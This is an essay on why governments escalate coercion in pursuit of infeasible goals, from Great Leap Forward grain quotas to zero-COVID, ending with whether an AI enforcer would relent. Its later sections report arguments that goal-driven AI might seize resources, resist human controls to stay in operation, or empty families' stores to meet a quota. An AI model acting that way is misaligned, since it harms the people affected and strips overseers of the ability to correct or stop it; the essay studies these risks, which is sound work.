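# Pursuing infeasible political goals through escalating means

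## What it means for a political goal to be out of reach

Governments sometimes set goals that nobody can meet. A state may order its villages to hand over more grain than the harvest can spare, as China did during the Great Leap Forward, the crash industrialisation drive that began in 1958. It may order its cities to hold infections at zero after a virus has begun to spread faster than quarantines can contain it. When grain deliveries fall short, an official can accept the smaller amount or send search parties to the farms, and states have often sent search parties. History, the theory of choice and, more recently, experiments with AI agents can help explain why states do this, what eventually makes them stop, and whether an AI system in charge of the same goal would stop too.

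An infeasible goal is one that no available combination of means can fully meet. The shortfall is the gap between the goal and what people achieve. To escalate is to respond to a shortfall with more burdensome or more coercive means while keeping the goal unchanged. To relent is to lower, suspend or abandon a goal because of the burdens of pursuing it, so a government that drops a target because a new minister prefers a different one has not relented.

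### When a goal counts as infeasible

Most of the difficulty lies in saying what "available" means. In *The feasibility issue*, the philosopher Nicholas Southwood sorts existing accounts of feasibility by whether they appeal to cost, probability or possibility. On a cost-based account, the United States cannot feasibly open its borders completely, because doing so would cost too much. Southwood objects that whether an option is too costly and whether it is feasible are different questions. People normally rule out infeasible options before they start deliberating, but they can still consider a ruinously costly one if every alternative costs even more. The distinction matters for coercive states because an official who thinks of a quota as costly, rather than infeasible, still has a reason to pursue it, especially when other people will bear the cost.

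On the probability-based account that Southwood developed with Geoffrey Brennan, a goal is feasible if the agent would be reasonably likely to achieve it by trying. A government cannot feasibly eradicate recreational drugs, because it would probably fail however hard it tried. This account has trouble with agents who cannot bring themselves to try. Southwood's example is a champion swimmer with a phobia of jellyfish, who could easily rescue a drowning man if he entered the water but will never enter it. Something similar may be true of a leader who could call off a failing campaign with one order but cannot bring himself to give it. States also consist of many people, and Southwood points out that each member of a group may be able to do his part even though the group cannot act together.

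David Wiens's possibility-based account, which Southwood also discusses, ties feasibility to the resources an agent has, including technology, institutions and motivation. The definition of an infeasible goal given above is closest to this account, but adds Southwood's condition that success by fluke does not count. Including motivation is awkward because force can then look like a way to add resources. If a goal is out of reach partly because people will not cooperate, a state that escalates can believe it is making the goal feasible.

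Some goals stay out of reach whatever means a state uses. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, an American federal law, required every pupil to be "proficient" in reading and mathematics by 2014. Richard Rothstein, Rebecca Jacobsen and Tamara Wilder argued in *"Proficiency for All" Is an Oxymoron* (Teachers College, Columbia University, 2006) that the goal could not be met by any deadline. The law called for a challenging standard, and a standard that challenges typical pupils will be too hard for some of those below them. Even in top-scoring Singapore, a quarter of pupils in 2003 would have ranked below proficient in mathematics on the American national assessment. The argument is strong against the law's stated ambition and somewhat weaker against its wording, since each state could choose its own pass mark. But the law exempted only 1 percent of pupils, so some children would have failed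 even a very low standard.

Other goals can be achieved, but only by causing harm that no one should accept. Soldiers can fill a grain quota by taking the growers' own food, but the growers then starve. Filling the quota is feasible by the strict definition, but it becomes infeasible if the state also insists that the growers survive, because no plan can do both. Whether a goal is feasible therefore depends partly on what else the state refuses to give up. Much of what matters morally in this subject concerns this middle case.

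A goal can also become infeasible after years of success, as China's zero-COVID goal did when the Omicron variant arrived. People who have seen a method work are likely to blame its later failure on poor execution.

People who fall short of a goal often find it hard to tell whether it is out of reach or they haven't tried hard enough, and the two explanations call for opposite responses. Millot (2007), writing in *Education Week*, denied that American schools were missing their yearly targets because the goal was unrealistic. He blamed a lack of political will and of capacity to change, and offered as an "existence theorem" the fact that some schools were succeeding, including some in poor city districts. Those schools showed that the yearly target was feasible in some places, but not that every school could reach it, let alone that every pupil could reach the final target. Still, Millot's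 reading was reasonable at the time, and a shortfall alone could not have refuted it, since schools could miss their targets for either reason.

### What a state can do about a shortfall

A state can respond in at least six ways: it can lower the goal, redefine success, postpone the deadline, falsify the record, apply more force, or abandon the goal. The American schools law is a mild example of nearly all of them.

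Lowering the goal means openly asking for less. Linn (2003), in *Accountability*, had argued early on for ambitious targets that schools could reach with enough effort and support. The Education Trust (2013), an advocacy group, later worked out what such a target might look like and compared it with gains that schools had actually made. In Massachusetts, 58 percent of elementary and middle school pupils were proficient in 2009. The group's proposed goal would have required a gain of 3.5 percentage points a year, enough to close half the distance to 100 percent in six years. This was still steep, but the fastest-improving tenth of the state's schools were already gaining more than four points a year. For African-American pupils, who started at 37 percent, the goal required about five points a year, and the schools where they were improving fastest were already gaining almost seven.

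Redefining success keeps the goal's wording but changes its meaning. Some American states set "proficient" at a level that would have counted as below basic on the national assessment, and Rothstein and colleagues expected more states to do the same if the demand for universal proficiency continued.

There were also proposals to move the deadline beyond 2014. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, calculated that large districts with high poverty would need thirty years to reach the target at their current pace, and that eleven large school systems would need fifty. These projections assume a constant rate of improvement. If Rothstein and colleagues are right, districts would never have gained the last few percent. ASCD's *Another Bite Out of the Apple* called a softer definition and a later deadline the easiest repairs, but said politicians avoided them because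 they did not want a reputation for lowering expectations.

Falsifying the record makes a goal appear to have been met while the shortfall remains. Local officials did this during the Great Leap Forward when they reported harvests far larger than the real ones. Unlike redefinition through a lowered pass mark, which is public and which anyone can compare with the old one, a false harvest figure leaves the top leaders unaware that there is a shortfall.

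In the American case, more force meant sanctions. A school that kept missing its targets moved from "improvement" to "corrective action" and then to "restructuring", while the demand for 100 percent stayed the same. The harm was not comparable to a famine, but the pattern still fits the definition of escalation above.

The goal eventually lapsed. At the end of 2014, a HuffPost commentary observed that the promise of full proficiency was disappearing with hardly any notice from national leaders or the press. Waivers had already released states from parts of the law. Wisconsin got its waiver partly by raising its pass marks to match the national assessment, so the state returned to an honest standard as it stopped facing an impossible demand.

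Different levels of government used several of these responses at the same time. The federal government kept the goal and punished schools, while states adjusted its definition. Pressure from a central government can therefore lead lower levels to evade the goal, and the central government may take the improved figures as proof that the pressure is working. Because governments had other options at every point, their choice to escalate needs explaining.

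### Maximisers, satisficers and constraints

The standard terms for systems that stop at a good enough result, and for those that don't, come from the economist Herbert Simon. Economic theory in his day assumed that people know their alternatives, can rank every outcome, and pick the highest-ranked option. An agent that chooses this way is a maximiser. It always prefers more of what it values and has no level at which it stops. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon saw no evidence that people facing complex choices carry out the computations this requires. He proposed that they instead set an aspiration level, the result they count as good enough, and take the first option that meets it. For example, a man selling his house decides that $15,000 is acceptable and takes the first offer that reaches it. A year later Simon named this behaviour "satisficing", and an agent that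 does it is a satisficer.

Simon proposed that a chooser's aspiration level changes with how easy it is to meet. When satisfactory options are easy to find, the chooser comes to expect more. When they are scarce, he comes to expect less, until something he can get looks satisfactory. Simon called this a "vague principle". *Satisficing*, a survey of later research by Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), describes a version with several aspiration levels, in which a house-hunter may lower his demand on one attribute, such as floor area, and hold firm on another. A state might relent partially in the same way, by cutting the tonnage it demands but keeping the delivery date.

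Simon also described a second way out, in which a chooser who finds none of the options he has considered satisfactory looks for others. Simon had seen friends and students do this when given a business puzzle whose options risked ruin. They kept trying to invent options that the puzzle did not allow. Some choosers mostly lower their aims and others mostly widen their search, and Simon called the latter more persistent. This is close to the choice between relenting and escalating, but a wider search may turn up something gentler, such as better seed, and persistence becomes escalation when the options still untried are harsh.

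Simon thought choosers could calculate how persistent to be if they knew how much effort finding new options would take and could weigh it against the gain, but that they generally know neither. His theory therefore describes how a search can end, but not where it should. Simon (1967) later considered competing needs in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*. He argued that a creature with many needs that can attend to only one thing at a time must have some mechanism for ending the pursuit of a goal, or a single goal would take up all its attention.

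Mathematicians and planners draw a related distinction between hard and soft constraints. A plan must meet a hard constraint even if other aims suffer, but it may miss a soft constraint and incur a stated penalty (called the penalty weight in optimisation). A hospital drawing up a rota might treat having a nurse on every ward every night as a hard constraint, and the nurses' weekend preferences as soft ones. If too many nurses fall ill, no rota meets the hard constraint, and the planner can't use it to decide which ward to leave uncovered. If ward cover were a soft constraint, the planner could decide by comparing the penalties for leaving different wards uncovered.

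Simon noted that a planner can write an aspiration level into a problem as one more constraint. A satisficer whose aspiration level cannot fall therefore has a hard constraint, and will search forever if the goal is infeasible. A maximiser with a soft constraint may leave part of the shortfall alone if closing it would reduce its objective by more than the penalty for leaving it. So one needs to know whether an enforcer's demand can be relaxed, as well as whether the enforcer maximises or satisfices.

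### Three views of what drives escalation

On one view, the goal itself causes the escalation. If a state demands all of the grain or zero infections, no amount of effort is enough, and anyone who takes the demand seriously will move from mild measures to harsh ones. On this view, an AI enforcer would escalate as officials did, and probably further, because exhaustion and pity would not slow it. The same system should stop if falling short carries a finite penalty.

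On the institutional view, escalation comes from the chain of command. Officials who fear punishment pressure the people below them and send false figures to the people above, so the leadership never learns that the goal has failed. An AI enforcer with accurate data and no career to protect should then escalate less than a frightened official, even under the same absolute goal. The prediction reverses if its operators reward it for reported success or feed it records written by frightened officials, since that would recreate the old incentives.

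A more hopeful view holds that a capable system would recognise that the goal cannot be met, deliver what it can, and tell the people in charge about the rest. Escalation should then become rarer as systems become more capable. Simon's work gives this view less support than it first seems to. His choosers settle because their knowledge and computing power are limited, and an enforcer with fewer limits could search much longer before it had to settle. A defender of the view could reply by citing Artinger and colleagues, who conclude that satisficing (settling for a good enough option) usually does worse than optimising where the options and their odds are known, but can do very well where nobody can list the possible outcomes in advance. Governing a country looks much more like the second case, and extra computing power does not obviously change that.

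The three views can all be partly true, but researchers can look for cases that would distinguish them. A purely institutional explanation would be hard to reconcile with an AI agent that sees accurate figures, has nothing to fear and still uses forbidden means. The claim that the goal alone drives escalation would be just as hard to reconcile with a state that keeps an absolute goal but stops escalating as soon as its leaders receive honest reports.

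## The view that an absolute goal leaves no stopping point

Critics of utopian politics worked out this view long before anyone applied it to machines. In his 1947 Brussels address *Utopia and Violence*, the philosopher Karl Popper started from an idea most people would accept, that an action is rational if it makes the best use of the available means to some end. In politics, this seems to require a government to settle its ultimate end first, draw up a blueprint of the ideal society and a route to it, and then judge each measure by whether it helps society along that route. Popper called this utopianism and thought it led to violence, however benevolent the end.

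Popper reasoned that science cannot choose between ends. Two planners with different ideals have no sure way to reach agreement by argument, so each has to win the other over or crush him. Building an ideal society also takes a long time, and people's ideas of what is desirable change as it goes on. If the planners revise the aim halfway, they may find that everything they have done leads away from the new one, and that the sacrifices they imposed achieved nothing. They can avoid this only by keeping the aim fixed, which he thought required propaganda, the suppression of criticism and the destruction of all opposition.

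In Popper's account, planners use violence to protect the goal from revision rather than to make up for falling short of it. He therefore explains why a state would refuse to lower a goal, but says less about why it would accept any sacrifice to reach one. Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas, took up that question in his 1988 lecture *The Pursuit of the Ideal*. He argued that if someone really believes a final solution to humanity's problems exists, then "no cost would be too high", because the reward is a just and happy life for everyone, forever. Berlin himself denied that such a solution could exist, because no society can fully realise all the values people hold, such as liberty and equality. If he was right, a perfect society is infeasible in the strict sense, and a state that puts it above everything else will keep imposing sacrifices for a goal it never reaches. Berlin added that the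 people who impose these sacrifices get into the habit of doing so.

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper contrasted utopian engineering, which rebuilds a whole society to a plan, with piecemeal engineering, which repairs one institution at a time. *The Politics of Democracy*, a 1951 review of the book, described utopian engineering as planning the means "in terms of an absolute end". Popper wrote that people who dream of a beautiful world give up reason for "a desperate hope for political miracles" (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2014).

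Popper did not object to ambitious goals as such. He pointed out that people had once declared civil peace unattainable, and that states had since built institutions that secured it. He advised reformers to fight concrete evils, such as poverty and disease, rather than pursue ideal societies. This distinction is hard to apply to the goals that states have actually escalated over, because some of those goals are concrete too. Disease is on Popper's own list, and a grain quota is a number of tonnes. But Popper also wanted reformers to look for remedies that do not create worse evils, and that condition seems to matter more. Of two health ministers fighting the same epidemic, one who asks whether a quarantine is doing more harm than the disease has a reason to stop, while one who must reach zero infections regardless of the harm does not.

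### The argument step by step

The argument can therefore do without utopia. It applies to any goal that someone has placed above everything else:

1. Reducing the shortfall takes priority over every other aim.
2. Some means not yet in use would reduce the shortfall further.
3. Therefore the enforcer must use that means.

Suppose a district owes 100 tonnes of grain and ordinary deliveries bring in 70. Officials search the barns and collect another 12 tonnes. They then seize 8 tonnes of seed grain and 6 tonnes of food that families have stored for the winter. The district has now delivered 96 tonnes, and the argument applies to the missing 4 just as it applied to the original 30. Each measure causes far more suffering than the one before, but suffering is not part of the argument's premises, so under the argument it is never a reason to stop.

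If the goal is infeasible and the state never gives it up, the escalation ends only when the state has nothing useful left to try. By then it will have done most of the harm it could.

The premises allow an official to start with mild measures. If he ranks the growers' welfare far below the quota but still cares about it a little, he will pick the milder of two measures that bring in the same amount of grain. He turns to harsh measures once the mild ones can bring in no more.

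The second premise can fail because a measure that reduces this year's shortfall may increase next year's. Officials who seize seed grain gain 8 tonnes now and lose part of a later harvest. If the goal is the most grain over ten years, even an official who cares about nothing else will leave the seed in the barn and keep the growers fit enough to plant it. But this protects people only as far as they are useful, so the official still has no reason to feed anyone too old to work.

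The first premise also assumes that 96 tonnes is better than 90. If the full 100 is a hard constraint, and officials are certain that the district can't deliver it, the quota gives them no reason to keep seizing grain. But officials are rarely certain, and an official who sees even a 1 percent chance that a village has hidden the missing grain has a reason to search it again.

### Artificial agents and bounded goals

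Uncertainty of this kind is central to the best-known version of the argument about AI. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) argued that limiting an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips to one million of them would not make it safe. A reasonable AI never assigns "exactly zero probability" to having failed, since it may have miscounted. Counting again makes success slightly more probable, so it has a higher expected value than stopping. Bostrom feared that such an AI would turn more and more of the world into equipment for this purpose, which he called infrastructure profusion. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, makes the same point with only ten paperclips.

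Suppose that after its first count the AI puts the chance of a mistake at one in a thousand, and that each recount cuts the remaining chance by nine-tenths. After five recounts the chance is one in a hundred million. An AI that values nothing except the goal still has a reason to recount a sixth time. If it gives even a little weight to the electricity it uses, it will stop once the gain from another count is worth less than the electricity. The AI therefore carries on because nothing competes with the goal, which is the first premise again, and the size of the target makes no difference. Popper thought it irrational to hope for a miracle, but doing so is a correct calculation for an agent that gives no weight to anything except its goal.

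Bostrom allowed that an AI might stop if it had a special kind of motivation, or if its goal included a penalty for strategies that affect too much of the world. A deadline would also help, because if the AI must have a million paperclips by midnight, nothing it does after midnight can change whether it succeeded. A yearly target adds another reason for restraint, because an AI that seized a city's power supply to recheck this year's total might provoke people into shutting it down before it could meet next year's target. States often set grain quotas by the year. A goal of zero infections is closer to Bostrom's example, since a government can never be quite sure that it has found every case and has to keep looking as long as it keeps the goal.

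Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute hold a broader version of the argument. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. On the book's website, *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* considers an AI that could satisfy most of its many goals with the output of one nuclear power plant. A diver whose equipment fails stops thinking about air once she has enough, but her wish to make the world better may have no limit, which would make her insatiable overall. Similarly, they argue, an AI would want all the remaining resources if just one of its goals had no upper limit, if it could never be certain of having met one of them, or if it wanted to defend something forever. Even an AI that only wanted a particular car to be red could keep checking the paint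 and building defences around the car.

In this version, no goal has to outrank the others. An AI could rank an unlimited goal last and still devote to it whatever resources its other goals leave over. The harm depends on what those other goals are. If the AI also wanted people to keep their food and land, and wanted it firmly enough, those things would not be left over. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to have no strong wish of that kind. Most of the danger they describe comes from that absence, because an unlimited goal alone would not produce it.

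A review in Lawfare called the book's central thesis unproven, partly because nobody has established how hard it is to give an AI the values its makers intend. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that some of the unintended preferences an AI might acquire would take little to satisfy, and that refusing to satisfy them needlessly turns a cooperative situation into an adversarial one. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this and answer that the AI's conduct will depend on whichever preference stays unsatisfied. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they also doubt that developers could give a very capable AI a lasting habit of stopping early.

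A more capable enforcer could also search longer than Simon's choosers before running out of means that still help, which would keep the second premise true. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that when developers optimise a system strongly for performance, they favour behaviour that keeps more routes to high performance open, such as staying in operation and gaining new abilities. Human controls close some of those routes, so the same pressure favours resisting the controls. Popper's planners had a similar reason to silence their critics, since a change of aim would have spoiled the plan. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need to limit optimisation on principle, because nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will start to work against the developers' intentions. Their case is mainly theoretical and concerns systems that pursue long-term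 aims with considerable independence.

### Whether any political goal is absolute

Real governments have more than one goal. A ruler who wants grain also wants revenue, public order and an army that obeys him, and he usually wants to stay in office more than any of these. Once seizures threaten his position, he has a reason to stop even if he doesn't care whether the growers live. The first premise therefore looks false for most regimes, and their escalation should have a limit.

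That limit may come very late, because a ruler's other aims restrain him only once his measures damage them. Seized grain, for example, is itself revenue, and it can keep the cities fed and quiet while the villages go hungry. In Sparta, Popper's own example of a closed society, having two goals instead of one did not protect individuals, because the same measures served both. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Spartan society concentrated almost entirely on internal stability and military prowess, and its constitution pursued both by putting the needs of the collective above those of the individual.

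Defenders of the view can also reply that doctrine makes some goals absolute. Popper was thinking of historicism, the belief that the future is fixed and knowable. Quillette's *The Open Society and Its New Enemies* (2025) restates his worry that leaders who believe this can excuse any amount of present suffering by pointing to the world to come, and can make any new information fit the prophecy. Such a leader starts to treat revenue and order as means to the goal instead of competing aims, and may come to see his own survival in office the same way.

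Popper thought the doctrine indefensible because nobody may treat the misery of one generation as a mere means to the happiness of later ones, however great that happiness or however many the generations. He argued that the same principle would require each later generation to give up its own happiness for the next, so the sacrifices would never produce the happiness meant to justify them. This is a good reason to reject the first premise, but a leader who has never doubted that premise will keep acting on it. Popper's account also suggests a more practical weakness, which is that a goal stays absolute only while somebody works to keep it so. The planners he describes need propaganda and force because people's aims change.

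The reply from doctrine can easily become circular, because one can call a goal absolute whenever a state presses on and deny that it was absolute whenever the state stops. To avoid this, historians have to judge a goal's priority by evidence other than the outcome, such as what leaders told officials to do when the quota left growers without food, or which failures they punished. The view can then be tested, since it predicts that officials under an absolute goal will give up measures that stop working, but will not give them up merely because they do more harm.

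If a government could give an AI the sole objective of zero infections, the first premise would be true by design. Like Bostrom's paperclip maker, the AI would have no army to placate, and nobody would have to keep it faithful to its goal, as they would with a doctrine. But developers train a system towards an objective rather than installing it directly, and Maier and colleagues argue that the result never matches the objective exactly. The training data are only a sample of the situations the system will meet, the model cannot represent every possible solution, and training stops short of the best solution it could represent. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that nobody knows how to put a chosen goal robustly into an AI built with modern methods. Both groups treat this as a danger, because the system may pursue something nobody asked for. It also weakens the claim that a government could make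 a political goal absolute by writing it down. An AI told to hold infections at zero might treat that target as one consideration among several, as many officials would, or it might treat as absolute a target that its makers meant to be flexible.

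## The view that fear and false reports cause the escalation

On the institutional view, a state can drive its officials to extreme measures by making their careers depend on a numerical target, even if nobody in the government ranks that goal above everything else. *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010) describes a campaign that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev began in December 1958 to match American meat consumption per head by 1965. This meant raising meat deliveries from 8 million tons to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, the party chief in Riazan province, made ambitious promises that Khrushchev endorsed in public, and other regions copied him. Farms slaughtered huge numbers of animals, including horses. Officials counted the same meat several times as it circulated between provinces, and recorded future deliveries as already made. In January 1961 the fraud became a public scandal,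 and Larionov shot himself. As long as Khrushchev believed the reports, he had no reason to lower the target, and the slaughter left fewer animals from which to meet it.

The spiral generally starts when the central government sets a numerical target and promotes or demotes officials by it. Officials who fall short report success anyway. If the leaders believe them, they raise the target. If not, they suspect that somebody is hiding the missing goods and order a search. Local officials then demand more and punish people more harshly than their orders require so that nobody can accuse them of being soft, and to do this they only have to care more about their jobs than about the people below them.

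Penalties in such systems also encourage false reports. According to Harrison, a Soviet factory director who missed his monthly plan by one percentage point lost a bonus usually worth 20 to 50 percent of his basic salary, and repeated failure could permanently damage his career. His superiors had little reason to expose false figures, because their own reputations depended on those figures, and people who did report fraud usually suffered for it. Purges can also change who holds office. The historian Dikötter writes in *Mao's Great Famine* that the party replaced unenthusiastic local officials with ruthless ones during the Great Leap Forward.

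### How a target grows on its way down

Officials often raise a target as they pass it down. China sets growth targets at five levels, from the central government to the township. Provinces typically aim higher than the centre, and cities often aim higher than their provinces, according to *How China's GDP Targets Shape Its Economy*, a brief from SCCEI, a research centre at Stanford University. In *Target Setting in Tournaments*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) found that provincial growth targets were generally 10 to 30 percent above the central one in the five-year plans they studied, which began between 1986 and 2016. In the annual plans for 2004 to 2015, cities added another two or three percentage points.

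Officials who each add a small margin to a quota can together make a feasible goal infeasible. Suppose the central government wants 100 tonnes of grain from a village, and the province, the prefecture, the county and the commune each add 10 percent to be safe. The province asks for 110 tonnes, the prefecture for 121, the county for 133 and the commune for 146. If the village can spare 105 tonnes without going hungry, it could have met the central government's demand, but it falls 41 tonnes short of the commune's quota.

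*Sixty Points On Working Methods* (Mao, 1958), written at the start of the Great Leap Forward, proposed making this kind of inflation official policy. The central government would have two production plans, one that it had to fulfil and a more ambitious one that it expected to fulfil. Local governments would have to treat the second plan as their minimum and set themselves another above it. Mao also wanted provinces, counties and communes to compare their results with one another, which gave each a reason to promise more.

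Liu and Zhou (2017), in *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine*, estimated the effects of such targets. From 1958 the central government assigned most counties a grain yield target based on their location. All the targets seemed unrealistic, but they varied by region, so Liu and Zhou could compare counties on either side of a line where the target changed. They found that higher targets led to excessive procurement and then to famine. A target one standard deviation higher raised the 1960 death rate by 18 per thousand. In other studies of the famine, Kung and Chen point to officials' career incentives, and Meng, Qian and Yared point to inflexible quotas. Someone who blames the goal can also accept Liu and Zhou's result, since a higher target is a more demanding goal.

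Targets can also grow when officials are not afraid. Li and colleagues attribute the increases to competition for promotion. An official with few rivals has a better chance of winning, so his superior can set a higher target before the official gives up. Contests at lower levels of the Chinese state have fewer contestants, which would explain why targets rise as they pass down the hierarchy. Consistent with this, provinces with fewer prefectures set higher targets.

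### How success leads to a harder target

Officials who meet a target can face a harder one next. Soviet planners practised "planning from the achieved level", basing next year's target on this year's output. According to Linz, in *Ratchet Effect*, a factory manager earned a bonus of 40 to 60 percent of his monthly salary for fulfilling the plan and more for beating it, but beating it also raised the next year's target with no matching increase in materials. Economists call this raising of targets after good results the ratchet effect. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, considered the practice almost universal in economic planning. The economist David Granick denied that the Soviet figures showed it, but *The ministry, plan changes, and the ratchet in planning* replied that his own Soviet sources did, and added East German data in which planners adjusted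 targets partly in response to results.

A manager who can produce 110 units against a target of 100 therefore has a reason to report 100. Linz writes that managers saved the spare materials for later, or made the extra goods and sold them unofficially.

The ratchet does more damage when officials exaggerate. Suppose the commune in the earlier example reports that the village has delivered all 146 tonnes, and the central government starts next year's plan from that figure. The same four margins then raise the village's quota to 214 tonnes, although the village can still spare only 105.

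When people hide a surplus, they also make it harder for leaders to believe in a real shortage. Dikötter shows that during the Great Leap Forward, farmers hid grain while local officials falsified the accounts. Leaders in the capital could not tell a village that had no grain from one that was hiding it, so they had a reason to search both. Each search gave villagers another reason to hide whatever they had left.

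### Why people tell a feared ruler less

In *The Dictator's Dilemma* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe described a more general form of this problem, which is that a dictator cannot use threats or money to find out whether his subjects really worship him. The Roman emperor Nero was proud of his lyre playing, and Greek cities regularly sent him every prize they had for it. Nero concluded that only the Greeks knew how to listen to music. The more people fear a ruler, the less willing they are to say anything that might displease him, so he knows less about what they think as his power grows.

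*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) models this mathematically. Let p be the ruler's estimate, before he sees any evidence, of the probability that he is popular, and let q be the probability that people will cheer him even if he is unpopular. In the model, people always cheer a popular ruler. Once he has heard them cheer, the probability that he is popular is p / (p + (1 − p)q). Suppose p is 40 percent. In a mild regime where q is 10 percent, cheering raises the probability to 87 percent. In a harsh regime where q is 90 percent, cheering raises it only to 43 percent, so the ruler learns almost nothing. The Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu seems not to have discounted the cheers he heard in this way. In late 1989 he spoke to a crowd in Bucharest that he expected to support him, but it jeered, and he was dead within four days.

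Wintrobe wrote about loyalty, but the same formula applies to harvests. If frightened villages report a full quota almost regardless of how much they have grown, the leaders learn very little from their reports.

Wintrobe inferred that repression makes a ruler less secure. Gehlbach and colleagues agree that a repressive ruler loses information, but they dispute Wintrobe's inference because a repressive state can also mobilise against its opponents more easily. In their model, the most repressive rulers stop relying on signs of support and send in the security forces whether or not there is a threat. A grain official may be in a similar position. If he cannot tell which villages are hiding grain, and searching takes little effort, he will search all of them.

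### Why numerical targets worked before they did harm

In *Seeking Truth and Hiding Facts* (2023), the political scientist Jeremy Wallace argues that governing by numbers served China well for a long time. He says that after Mao's death in 1976, the party's leaders gave local officials more freedom to pursue growth and deliberately watched only a few figures, such as GDP, government revenue and investment. Wallace calls this "limited, quantified vision". The leaders could monitor these figures easily, and the approach rewarded officials who found their own ways to make the local economy grow, and the lives of hundreds of millions of people improved.

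But the figures left out corruption, pollution and debt, which built up while the leaders were not monitoring them. *Taming Cycles* (Chang, Wang and Xiong, 2025) found that regions that fell short of their growth targets built more infrastructure, sold more land and borrowed more. It also found that governments raised targets quickly in booms and lowered them slowly in slowdowns. In 2013 Zhou Benshun, the top party official in Hebei province, confessed on national television that he had cared a great deal about the speed of development and less about "people's own interests".

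Some officials adjusted their reported figures to meet their targets. *GDP Management to Meet or Beat Growth Targets* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2018) found that prefectures just met or beat their targets about five times as often as they just missed them. Honest results would not normally change so sharply at the target. The pattern was stronger among governors who lacked political connections to higher officials and presumably had less protection if they missed. This difference is some of the best evidence for the institutional view, because both groups of governors worked under the same system of targets.

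In a newspaper column, Wallace (2022) saw the same pattern in the zero-COVID policy. The leadership could judge every subordinate by a clear target of zero cases, and at first this stopped the spread of the virus. When new variants made the target nearly impossible to meet, officials kept confining residents and withheld treatment from people with other illnesses, because they had more reason to care about their superiors than about the public.

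Wallace's history also suggests that career pressure alone does not explain severe coercion. The same sort of pressure helped produce decades of growth when officials could reach their targets by building and investing. It may lead to severe coercion only when the goal is infeasible.

### What an enforcer without a career would change

If officials' fear for their careers and false reports drive the escalation, an AI enforcer with no job to lose should stop it. It would pass on the central government's demand for 100 tonnes without adding a margin. If the central government itself demanded 146 tonnes, the AI would report that the village could spare only 105 and that the goal was infeasible. The leaders would then have the figure that frightened officials used to withhold, and they could end the escalation by lowering the quota.

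But villagers would have the same reasons to hide grain from an AI as from an official, so the AI's figures could still be wrong. The leaders would also have to believe the AI when it reported that the barns were empty, though this might be easier if they knew it gained nothing by lying.

Stalin tried to get something similar from people. According to Harrison, he relied on a few specialised agencies, in planning, statistics, party discipline and police work, to tell him the truth. One of them, the party's control commission, investigated misconduct by party members. It uncovered fraud, but it weighed the evidence against the offender's political value, and the authorities tended to forgive party members who offended.

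### When leaders know and press on

Accurate reports don't help if the ruler will not act on them. When the Asian financial crisis struck in 1998, China's central government set a growth target of 8 percent and urged local governments to guarantee it. Li and colleagues note that the target was widely thought virtually impossible to meet that year. The leaders used the target to show how urgently they wanted to avoid a collapse, so a report that it could not be met would probably not have changed their minds.

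Mao also knew that officials were exaggerating. In November 1958, according to Dikötter, he turned against local officials who set inflated targets, but he continued to push collectivisation. The following summer Mao (1959) asked for a book about people who had upheld the truth during the Leap and "did not make false reports". A year earlier the party had repressed hundreds of thousands of members who criticised its economic policy, so officials had good reason to doubt that honesty was safe. Stalin, too, knew a good deal about conditions in the villages during the grain campaign of 1932–33.

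A defender of the institutional view can reply that fear also affects the people who receive the reports. Wallace thought that China's local and national leaders probably realised by May 2022 that continuing zero-COVID was a mistake, but that none of them felt secure enough to correct it. They had presented the policy as proof that their system was superior, so changing it might have looked like admitting that the system was not.

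If that is right, better information solves only part of the problem. A leader who fears for his position may still refuse to lower the quota after an honest AI tells him that nobody can fill it. He can then order the AI to continue, and having no career to protect doesn't give the AI a reason to refuse.

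## The view that a capable system would settle for less

An AI might still refuse if it understood what the quota was for. Richard Loosemore made a general case for this in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). The nanny is an AI that tries to make people happy by putting everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore called scenarios like this "logically incoherent". He argued that an AI clever enough to carry out the plan would have overwhelming evidence that its makers meant something else by happiness, and could ignore that evidence only if it assumed its own planning could not be wrong. He called this assumption the doctrine of logical infallibility. In a longer essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he predicted that such an AI would notice the incoherence in its design and modify itself to become more stable and probably safer.

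Suppose the leaders ask a district for 100 tonnes of grain because they expect it to harvest 400 and think it can spare a quarter. The harvest comes to only 240 tonnes. Officials can collect 60 tonnes from the barns, or 80 if they also take the food families have stored at home, but no measure will bring in 100. An AI that knows how the leaders arrived at their figure can work out that they would have asked for 60 if they had foreseen the harvest. It can deliver 60, leave the families' food alone and report why the rest is missing.

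The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are optimistic for a different reason. They regard AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity (Berkman Klein Center, 2025), and think an AI that took commands too literally would fail in minor jobs, so nobody would trust it with important ones. This argument is more convincing for quotas that a district can fill. Trials with feasible quotas would not show what an AI does when a quota cannot be met, and a government that promotes zealous officials might not count a raid on the families' food as a failure.

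### Whether understanding a goal changes it

In *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one commenter replied that Loosemore had confused doubt about beliefs with doubt about goals. An AI can doubt its beliefs and still have no way to conclude that its goal is mistaken. If its goal is to make people's brain chemistry resemble some training data as closely as possible, evidence that people hate the result doesn't count against the goal. Likewise, an AI whose objective is tonnes delivered could explain perfectly why the leaders chose 100 and still empty the houses, because the leaders' reasons are not part of its objective.

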